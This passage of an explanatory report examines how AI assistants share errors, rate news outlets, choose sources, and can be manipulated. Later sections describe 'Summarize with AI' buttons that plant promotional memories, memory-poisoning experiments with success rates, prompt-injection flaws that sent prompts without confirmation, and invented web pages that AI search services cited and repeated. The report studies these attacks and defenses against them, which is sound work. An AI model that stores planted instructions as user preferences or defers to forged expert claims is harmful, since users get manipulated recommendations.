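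If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two applicants on the same list. The good applicant ranks first 70% of the time and second 15% of the time, so one of the firms hires her 85% of the time. If both use interviewers, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm judges afresh between her and the remaining weak applicant, and picks her 70% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires her 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time.

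The less accurate interviewers do better as a pair than the shared algorithm does, because the second can correct the first one's mistake. But each firm has a reason to buy the algorithm whatever the other does, so sensible choices by each firm lead to a worse overall result. When both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of getting the good applicant, and would have only a 40.5% chance if it alone went back to its interviewer.

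This result applies only partly to AI advisors because it depends on competition. Once one firm hires a candidate, the other can't, but two shoppers can usually buy from the same shop. The result applies better when landlords choose among tenants or lenders among borrowers. Shoppers still have a similar incentive to rely on a shared advisor. Each compares the advisor's 5% error rate with their own 10%, and has no reason to consider that losing their independent opinion could leave others without a warning.

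### Asking more than one assistant

A cautious user could ask three assistants and follow the majority. If each assistant errs 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if half of each assistant's errors come from a cause that misleads all three at once, such as a false article they all read, the majority is wrong about 2.7% of the time. Adding more assistants of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 2.5%, the rate of shared errors.

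The risk therefore depends on how much language models' errors overlap, which several groups have tried to measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-assessment task. It found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. If this pattern persists, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but they will have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

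*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to have high confidence. The sample is small, and not every comparison was statistically significant. According to the paper, some shared errors may have come from flawed questions, which would be less worrying.

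The most direct test of majority voting is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which put legal questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

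The paper also reports that, on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infers that the group "knows" the answer. That inference is too generous, because if each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include a correct answer about 98.7% of the time. A majority vote can still be safer than picking a single model blindly, since somebody without the answer key may not know which model is best.

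These tests used exam questions, on which two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. When the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", two assistants that are both wrong about a seller always agree, so what matters is whether they fail on the same sellers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also applies to such verdicts: of all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both are wrong in the same way. For the two assistants in the example above, this share would be about 3% if their errors were independent and 34% if half the errors had a shared cause. The true value for shops is unknown. Even if different chatbots rated news outlets similarly, that would not prove that the ratings are right.

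Asking a second assistant is most useful when the two disagree, because at least one must be wrong and the user knows to look further. Agreement is weaker evidence. A check that relies on different evidence, such as calling the bank on a number from an old statement or asking a friend who has bought from the shop, probably adds more than a fourth or fifth assistant.

### AI answers at The Washington Post

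People who use the same AI system might also end up reading about the same few subjects. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from a randomized experiment at The Washington Post, covering 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website between 1 October and 7 November 2024. One group saw ordinary search results. The other group also saw an AI answer above the results, which cited up to five articles from the Post's archive.

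The researchers sorted the articles into 58 topics and called the 14 that reached the most readers "shared information". Readers with AI answers received 69% more shared information than the others, but their attention was also more spread out. Across the whole group, the share of attention going to the ten most popular topics fell from 41.1% to 36.7%, and the average reader's consumption was equivalent to an even spread over 5.55 topics, up from 4.58.

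These findings are compatible because one concerns an amount and the other a proportion. Total consumption rose by 82%, because readers searched more often and each search delivered more information. Shared information rose by 69%, while information on the other 44 topics rose by about 95%. Readers therefore received more information on shared topics, but those topics fell from about 50% of the total to 46%.

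Most of the increase came from the AI answers themselves, which the researchers counted as consumed whenever the page displayed them, even if nobody read them. When only the articles people opened are counted, shared topics reached slightly fewer readers with AI answers (35.1%) than without (36.9%). The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the system showed people than of what they learned.

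The study by Lee and colleagues is still good evidence against the idea that a shared AI system must narrow what people read about. But it measured topics, not accuracy, and a group can read about many topics while relying on one system to summarize all of them. In January 2009, one faulty list put the same warning on nearly all of Google's search results, even though the results were as varied as usual. The Post's readers also did not need the AI to judge which outlets to trust, since every article came from the same newspaper. Services such as Google's AI Overviews choose among many publishers, and the researchers note that such services could broaden the range of topics while sending readers to a narrow set of sources.

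## Chatbots as raters of news outlets

An assistant that searches the whole web has to decide which publishers to rely on, even if the user never asks about them. To test how well language models can do this, researchers have asked them to rate thousands of news outlets and compared the ratings with those of human experts.

### Why agreement between models proves little

Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave eight models from 2024 the domain names of 7,523 news websites. Three models were from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, three were different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and two were Google Gemini models. Each model rated a site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if it did not know the site. The researchers compared these ratings with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings, which largely agree with one another.

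They compared raters by rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and measures how similarly two raters order the same outlets. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* outlets without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an outlet's two ranks. Suppose an expert ranks five outlets A, B, C, D, E. A model that ranks them B, A, C, E, D has a correlation of 0.8 with the expert. One that ranks them A, D, C, B, E has a correlation of 0.6.

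On the 3,606 sites that all eight models rated, the average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.81. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.59 between a model's ratings and the experts', although the eight individual correlations it shows range from 0.48 to 0.58.

The gap is a sign of shared error. If two models had nothing in common except what each got right by the experts' standard, their correlation with each other would be only about 0.59 × 0.59, or 0.35. After removing the part that the experts' ranking explains, the two models still correlate at about

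(0.81 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.71

This roughly means that when one model rates an outlet higher than the experts do, the others usually do too. Experts can be wrong, so the models may sometimes share an insight that the experts lack. Even so, a reader who checks ChatGPT's rating against Gemini's gets much less independent evidence than their agreement suggests.

Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarize descriptions of outlets in their training data, much of which is probably the same at all three companies. If so, someone could influence several assistants at once by publishing fake review sites that praise an outlet.

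The models also made some of the same obvious mistakes. Five of the eight mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often replied that they had no information about a site and less often made something up.

To test for political bias, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 outlets whose audiences lean toward one US party. They subtracted the experts' rating from the model's, so that real differences in quality would not look like favoritism. By this measure, seven of the eight models favored left-leaning outlets. They then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the model it was a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. All eight models favored left-leaning outlets when told they were Democrats and right-leaning outlets when told they were Republicans.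 Telling a model it was an Independent reduced the bias and made its ratings more accurate.

An operator could therefore shift an assistant's ratings of thousands of outlets with a single line. A stored note about a user's politics might have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test that.

### Judging an outlet by its reputation

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each model read the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets, rated each outlet reliable or unreliable, and listed keywords to explain its rating. The researchers did not tell the models what "reliable" meant. They compared the models' ratings with those of two expert raters, the company NewsGuard and the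 website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC).

The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the outlets it considers reliable, of which Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% and GPT-4o mini rejected 32%.

Almost half the outlets in the sample were unreliable, so false alarms look less serious than they would be for most readers. Suppose 90 out of 100 outlets that a reader asks about are reliable. A model that flags 35% of the reliable outlets and 90% of the other ten will issue about 40 warnings, more than 30 of them wrong.

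The models wrongly flagged reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this is because extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so a model may confuse a legitimate conservative newspaper with a conspiracy site that uses similar words. They do not attribute the errors to a partisan preference.

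The researchers argue that the models imitate judgment from wording without carrying it out. When they gave the models only a site's address, without its homepage, Gemini's accuracy score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Most of the verdict therefore cannot have come from reading the site. The keywords also looked like word association, with "trump", "biden" and "deep state" often accompanying a verdict of unreliable and "local news" a verdict of reliable. The researchers call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. A member of the group said in Scientific American that "where a human judges, a model correlates." *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) extends the argument to language models in general.

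A homepage is a poor basis for judging an outlet. A dishonest publisher can write a sober homepage, and the page will not show how many of the outlet's past stories turned out to be false. Professional fact-checkers use lateral reading, which means leaving the site to look up what others say about it. A model that recalls an outlet's reputation is using the same kind of evidence, and Goldman's list of evidence that novices can use to judge experts includes both track records and appraisals by other experts. The keywords a model gives to explain its verdict are weak evidence of how it reached that verdict, because a model's explanation may not reveal what produced its answer.

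Loru and colleagues' experiment with people also weakens their case. Fifty participants in Rome and a set of software agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Italian outlets by the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 outlets both groups could assess, the agents flagged every outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they also rejected many that it considers reliable. The participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. People gave more weight to tone and writing quality, while the model ranked openness about ownership among its top three criteria, as fact-checkers tend to do. The sample is small, but the results suggest that many readers would spot more unreliable outlets with the model than without it.

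*Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* offers mixed evidence from another field. A panel of three models scored 80 summaries on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. The panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the experts' average, compared with 0.82 between a typical expert and the other experts. However, the panel barely distinguished between the four qualities, so its scores give little indication of why a summary rated well or poorly.

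An assistant that rates news outlets by recalling their reputations cannot help with a site that launched last month, because the site has no reputation yet. It also misleads readers when a new owner has lowered the standards of an old newspaper. Readers are especially likely to need advice in such cases. The assistant can search for newer evidence, but then it has to decide which pages to believe.

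### Labels that anyone can write

Two experiments from 2026 examined how models make that decision. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 publicly downloadable models from 2024 and early 2025, drawn from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model read two tables about an invented person, place or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and named different sources, such as a government registry and a social media user. The experiment measured how much the source names shifted the model's answer.

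Government agencies influenced the models most, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. All the sources were fictitious, so an official-sounding name was enough to influence them.

When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the model contradicted its own behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model's rating of an outlet is therefore only a rough guide to how much the model will rely on it.

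Repetition could overturn the ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all the models switched to the social media version. The second copy came from the same account, so, like Goldman's blind follower, it added no evidence. When a single table listed two different accounts as joint sources, the models stayed with the government's version. They were responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

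Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but not enough. Retraining one small model and telling it to consider credibility removed up to 79% of the effect. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, so assistants that reason first may do better. But propagandists already publish enough to exploit this weakness. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 per claim.

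The word "expert" can similarly sway a model's answer. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) put yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024 and 2025: Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They added a line saying that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. That answer was right only half the time, whichever group was named.

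| Type of question | Followed nine "experts" who were wrong | Followed nine "language models" that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have given some of these wrong answers anyway, but the label causes the gap between the columns. Friends had about as much influence as other language models. In a second test, where an expert and a language model disagreed, the models seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved toward the expert 81% to 95% of the time.

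Deferring to nine real experts would usually be sensible, but the models had no way to check whether these were real. A credential is good evidence only if it is harder for an impostor to get than for an expert. A medical degree qualifies because it takes years to earn and a patient can verify it with the university. The words "nine experts agree" are weak evidence because a fraudster can type them as easily as a doctor can, which is why some attack tests use forged credentials. An assistant can guard against this by looking up the named expert or agency somewhere that whoever wrote the page does not control. The check fails if the same person has also planted the confirming page.

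### Which sources assistants cite

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four chat assistants through their ordinary web pages in the second half of 2025. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, and put each one to every assistant in six ways, three in the voice of someone checking the claim and three in the voice of someone who believed it. They then classified the websites the assistants cited, mainly by MBFC's ratings, and left out sites without a rating.

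| Assistant | Credible citations | Non-credible citations | Average sources per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

The remaining citations went to sites in between, such as social media. Non-credible sites made up a small share of all citations, but GPT-5 cited so many pages that about one in seven of its chats included a disinformation site. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of its citations were to non-credible sites. Across all four assistants, about three quarters of the roughly 130 disinformation citations on the war were to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o also cited somewhat more non-credible sites when the user seemed to believe the claim, though this could be due to chance.

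An assistant may cite a bad site to refute it, so Vykopal and colleagues also checked which statements in the answers relied on the cited sites. Non-credible sites supported less than 1.5% of each assistant's factual statements. Qwen Chat rarely cited such sites, but in the answers that cited at least one, about 60% of the factual statements relied on them. Fact-checkers had already debunked all the claims tested, which probably made the test easier than one using new rumors would be.

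GPT-5 cited credible sources more often when it switched to its slower "thinking" mode, which it did in 58 of 600 chats. Credible citations rose from 70% to 86%, and non-credible ones fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. The system switched modes automatically, so the questions may also have differed between the two groups of chats.

For more ordinary questions, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares Google and Bing with six AI search services, including ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, using 55,936 queries run in the summer of 2025. The AI services cited about four pages per answer, compared with ten on a page of traditional search results, and 37% of the websites in the study appeared only in AI answers. By MBFC's ratings, the AI services' sources were no more credible overall than those of Google and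 Bing.

Gemini scored lowest, mainly because Wikipedia made up 41% of its rated citations and MBFC gives Wikipedia a middling score. A reader who trusts Wikipedia more than MBFC does would rank the services differently.

All the models in these audits date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the exact percentages are out of date. GPT-5's results suggest that models that reason more choose better sources.

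### NewsGuard as a dependency

The expert raters can also be a single point of failure. All four audits that score outlets or citations rely on NewsGuard, MBFC or a list that includes both. If these raters share a mistake, a model that repeats it will count as accurate.

NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 using nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. The score measures the outlet's practices, not the reliability of any particular article. NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers and technology companies. Microsoft licensed them, and its Bing chatbot used them after launching in 2023.

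Outsiders cannot easily tell how many other assistants rely on the same ratings. Yang and Menczer point to leaked instructions for some assistants to favor credible sources when they search, but the companies have not confirmed these instructions, and the leaks do not show how the models judge credibility.

NewsGuard also audits chatbots, which gives it a conflict of interest because AI companies are potential customers for its data. Its audits mix neutral questions with leading ones and with requests from users who want to produce propaganda. NewsGuard defends this mix as realistic because people use chatbots in all these ways, but the combined failure rate is a poor measure of the risk to someone who asks a neutral question. Readers also can't use the results to choose a chatbot, because NewsGuard's stated policy is not to name individual ones.

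NewsGuard's best-known critics are conservatives who say it marks down right-leaning outlets unfairly. One is the broadcaster Newsmax, which objected to its own rating, according to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026). Techdirt sides with NewsGuard and regards the ratings as opinions that the US Constitution protects. Replacing NewsGuard with a language model probably wouldn't satisfy these critics, because the models that Loru and colleagues tested rated right-leaning outlets more harshly than NewsGuard did.

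The FTC, the US regulator in the TRUSTe case, demanded documents from NewsGuard for an investigation into what *FTC Won't Quash NewsGuard Subpoena* (Perlman, 2026) describes as an alleged advertising boycott of conservative publishers. As a condition of their merger, the FTC also barred the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG from doing business with NewsGuard, according to *News-Rating Biz Escalates Fight Against 'Retaliatory' FTC Deal* (Koenig, 2026).

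NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions. According to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026), the FTC replied that it was conducting an antitrust investigation, not retaliating. If NewsGuard is right, a government can put pressure on a rater by cutting off its customers. The FTC suspects that advertisers who share a rater can together deprive a publisher of income. An AI company that builds the ratings into an assistant takes on both risks.

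The FTC later dropped its demand for documents after reaching a settlement, which NewsGuard says also keeps it from selling to advertising agencies. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to issue an injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. She allowed NewsGuard to ask again, but it appealed immediately. In the latest reported step, in autumn 2026, appeals judges in Washington asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

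## Website buttons that told assistants whom to trust

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to get visitors' AI assistants to trust them. The button opened the assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

### From a click to a stored preference

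The method combines two ordinary features of assistants. First, a link can carry a prompt, so clicking it opens the assistant with the prompt already in the text box. *Share to AI*, the description of a plugin that adds buttons with these links to websites, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search among the services that accept them. For others, including Gemini and Copilot, the plugin copies the prompt and shows instructions to paste it in.

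The other feature is memory, the assistant's stored notes about the user. Depending on the assistant, either the model or a separate program that reads the conversation decides what to save. When the user returns, the system gives the model either all the notes or those that seem relevant to the new question. According to *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), the model receives the notes as trusted context, so one planted note affects every request for which the system retrieves it.

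Suppose a shoe shop puts the button under an article about running injuries. A reader clicks it in March, and her assistant summarizes the article and saves a note that the shop is an authority on running shoes. In May, when she has probably forgotten the button, she asks where to buy a pair. The assistant treats the note as her own preference and recommends the shop.

The safeguard against instructions in web pages offers little protection here, because the company's text arrives as part of the user's own message, and the model may have no way to distinguish it from what the user wrote.

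### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One company sold security products. Most of the examples Microsoft published were instructions to remember a site as a good source on some topic, but the most aggressive were instructions to store whole passages of advertising copy. One prompt promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site's.

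All 31 were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Many had probably just followed marketing advice. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) had presented the method the previous June as "SEO for AI memory" (SEO is the practice of getting websites to rank higher in search engines). He suggested that online shops get customers to click before Black Friday, so that assistants would already know the brand when people asked what to buy. He also gave away a link generator and a plugin, and other ready-made tools followed. Ainauten's *AI SUMMARY WIDGET* has a "Cite & Remember" setting, which adds a request that the assistant treat the site's content as an authoritative reference.

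The practice continued after Microsoft's report. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes a consent-management software company whose blog buttons sent assistants a prompt to mark it as a source of expertise. A web security company put "ask AI" buttons on pages comparing it with its competitors. The prompt contained instructions to rely only on the company's own page and to save its site as a trusted source, though a visitor might have clicked for a second opinion. Reflectiz sells a service that detects such links, so it benefits from alarm about them, but anyone can inspect a button's link to see what it contains.

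Unlike the TRUSTe seal, these buttons involve no inspection at all, since each company certifies itself.

### The marketers' defense

Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* argues that most of these buttons are harmless because readers choose to click them, can see and edit the prompt before sending it, and change only their own assistant. On this view, the button works like a bookmark. The article accepts that hidden instructions are deceptive, but defends a seafood recipe's button that asks the assistant to write a summary and to associate the blog with expertise in that kind of cooking.

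A bookmark is a fair comparison for a button labeled "Remember this site" but a poor one for "Summarize with AI", because someone who wants a summary has not asked for advice that favors the site months later. A stored note can also affect answers when the user never mentions the site, whereas a bookmark does nothing until its owner opens it.

Usage figures from the food blog Leite's Culinaria suggest that readers want ingredient substitutions from such buttons more than summaries. The four most popular functions drew about 9,300 clicks, including 5,416 for substitutions and only 745 for summaries. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 in one five-month period to 1,835 in the same months a year later. But the blog had introduced written summaries along with the buttons, and there was no comparison group, so the figures can't show that planted memories brought in the visitors. Search Engine Land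 itself finds no evidence that buttons increase AI citations at scale.

### How often a planted memory works

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or how many later recommendations changed. Because it looked at links in email, its count is also weak evidence of how common the buttons are on websites. Microsoft illustrates a successful case with an invented website, which the assistant's saved memories listed as a trusted source. But it says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

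There seems to be no published success rate for the buttons themselves. The closest measurement comes from Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), who hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings. In *Hidden in Memory*, they had six models process the documents and checked whether the models stored a false memory about the user. They then tested in new conversations whether the system recalled the memory and whether the memory changed the model's behavior. In one example, a marketing page makes an assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink.

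The table shows results for memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, in cases where the model managed its own memory and the later question was on a related topic.

| Model | False memory stored | Stored memory recalled | Recalled memory affected the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
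| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

Pulipaka and colleagues report that the whole chain succeeded 41% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, but at most 1% of the time when the later question was on an unrelated topic. A planted note about running shoes would therefore have little effect on a conversation about taxes, but the shoe shop only needs it to affect conversations about shoes.

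These rates may not carry over to the buttons. The researchers had one language model write the hidden instructions and another criticize them, over many rounds, until the instructions worked reliably. A simpler attack, which put the instruction in a fake user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models and never on Claude. The prompts Microsoft found were also simple, but they arrived as the user's own words, which models are more likely to follow than text in a document. The experiment is better evidence for the later steps, since a stored note probably has much the same effect however it got there.

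The attack also worked on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, in 24 of 25 trials on each. The researchers chose those trials from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the weakness exists in real products but doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

### Why outsiders can't see it

Microsoft compares the practice to search spam, which pushes a site up the search results, and to adware, which keeps showing ads on a person's computer. With search spam, competitors, researchers and the search company can run the same search and see the suspicious result. A planted memory is stored in one account, so someone who tests the assistant from a new account won't find it.

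Outside testers therefore see a different advisor from the one the user has. Marketers have the same problem. Yesilyurt says in *ChatGPT's Personal Memory Affects Everything In Responses* (2025) that personalization creates a blind spot for anyone tracking a brand's visibility in ChatGPT.

A planted memory also lasts longer than an ordinary prompt injection, which typically stops working when the conversation ends, according to a security specialist quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). The memory can come up weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

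People who post on a favored site may benefit too. Many of the sites in Microsoft's sample had comment sections or forums. If an assistant has noted that a whole site is authoritative, it may give extra weight to whatever strangers post there. A fraudster would then only need to leave a comment on a site the assistant already trusted. Microsoft describes this as a possibility and reports no case of it. But it is plausible, because Schuster and colleagues found that models give weight to a source's name without checking who wrote the text. The note could also remain in place after a new owner took over the site's address and misused it.

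Each click affects only one account, so the buttons have a narrower reach than a page planted on the open web. But a button on a popular site could put the same note into thousands of accounts. Those users would make the same mistake, and each would think the recommendation was personal. The operator is best placed to notice because it could search many users' memories for the same phrase, but that would mean looking through private notes.

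### What each defense asks of the user

The earliest chance to stop the attack is before the prompt runs, but this requires the assistant to wait for the user to press Enter, and the user to read the text and recognize the extra request. In April 2025, however, the security company Tenable told OpenAI that a link could submit a prompt to ChatGPT without confirmation, including one that wrote to memory. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI released a fix that month, but Tenable found in May that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission, using a browser signal that shows whether a request came from another website.

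Claude's website waited for the user to press Enter before running a prompt, and *Share to AI* says Claude may also show a security warning. Reflectiz's claim that the prompts run immediately in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok is therefore too broad. But reading the prompt did not always protect the user. Luz (2026) reported in *Claudy Day* that a link could hide part of a prompt from the user in the text box while Claude still processed it. Anthropic fixed that flaw. The National CIO Review's *Claude Flaws Reveal New Security Risks for AI Agents* describes another, which let a link send a prompt in Claude's desktop app without the user's approval.

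After clicking the button, the user can review the assistant's saved memories and delete any that seem wrong. Microsoft recommends this, although it also says most users wouldn't know how to check or repair a manipulated memory. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is several menus deep. The user also has to recognize the planted entry, and a note that a certain health site is reliable looks much like something she might have said herself. This is harder if the assistant merges its notes into a summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a ChatGPT user complains on OpenAI's forum that such a summary replaced a list of entries that users could correct or delete individually.

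Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This only helps if the user is already suspicious and then opens the references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users rarely open them. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest click rate of the systems tested, users clicked only about 12% of the time.

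Filtering requires almost no effort from the user. The operator blocks known patterns, such as links whose prompts contain words like "remember" and "trusted". This may be why some of the earlier behavior in Copilot stopped, although Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts its filters catch. But a company can evade a keyword filter by rewording its prompt, and a stricter filter will also block some requests from people who want their assistant to remember a favorite shop.

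Operators can also separate the user's instructions from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by putting markers around each document and telling the model not to form memories from anything inside them. Combined with a general warning, this cut the share of false memories stored to below 4% on four of the six models, but GPT-5.4 still stored 16% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 68%. With warnings refined by automated testing, no model stored more than about 6%. However, when the researchers let the attack adapt to those warnings, the rate on Kimi K2.6 went back up to 65%.

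Even a perfect version of this defense could miss the buttons, because it protects against text in documents and the button's text arrives in the user's message. The assistant would have to track which words the user typed and which came from a link. OpenAI's browser signal provides some of that information, but OpenAI described using it only to control automatic submission. An assistant could also use it to check with the user before saving anything, by asking, "The link you clicked includes an instruction to treat this website as a trusted source. Should I follow it?" Answering would take a second or two, and the user would still know where the request came from.

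## Planted web pages that assistants cite and endorse

A planted web page, unlike a "Summarize with AI" button, can mislead users who never click on anything. Planting pages is one form of generative engine optimization (GEO), the marketing practice of writing or placing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. Much of GEO is innocent, such as writing a clear product description.

For a planted page to succeed, the assistant must first find and cite it, then endorse it by presenting its claim or product to the user as the assistant's own recommendation. These stages are separate because an assistant can cite a page and still reject what it claims.

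### Which sites assistants cite

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University studied the first stage. In March 2026, they asked ten AI search services 120 questions about products, software, news and opinions. Four of the services serve mainly English speakers (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) and six are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

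A few sites received a large share of the citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 70.8% of citations on Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, and 20.5% on DeepSeek, the least concentrated service. A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. None of the other nine services, including the five other Chinese ones, cited Baijiahao. Overall, Baidu's sites received about 14 times as large a share of citations on Wenxin as on the other services.

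The services differed a fair amount in which sites they cited most. On average, the top-20 lists of two services had about six or seven sites in common, though Google and Grok shared eight of their top ten. A page planted on one site will therefore usually reach some assistants and not others, so asking a second assistant probably helps more against a single planted page than against an error that both models learned in training. But an attacker can post on several sites, and can find out which ones an assistant cites most by asking it questions and noting the citations.

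On average, about 13 of a service's top 20 sites accepted posts from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and found low or moderate obstacles to both on 15 of them. Eighteen of the 22 published new posts within minutes or without any visible review. Reddit was stricter, because newcomers need a record of posts that other users have approved. This requirement works like the dues that Friedman and Resnick recommend for new identities.

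### What happened to the invented posts

To see whether posts on these platforms reach users, the researchers invented a "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to reduce bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. They published articles about it on nine platforms, with made-up names and figures so that they could recognize their own material in an answer. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days. Once a service had started citing them, on average 63% of its answers cited the articles and 32% repeated one of the made-up details.

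The articles on the Cactus Gravity Protocol had no competition because nobody else had written about it. The researchers also published articles on whether AI will replace junior programmers, which many websites already discuss. Only three services cited these, and they repeated the invented details in just 3.5% of their later answers. Three services also cited articles about an invented keyboard fairly often, but they repeated its distinctive claims in only 4.7% of later answers. Across all three topics over the week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article.

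DeepSeek cited none of them. It also cited nothing when the researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a soy milk shop and a theme park. Nine of these topics each got citations from three to eight services. The tenth, a storage box for scents, got none, apparently because the services misread its name.

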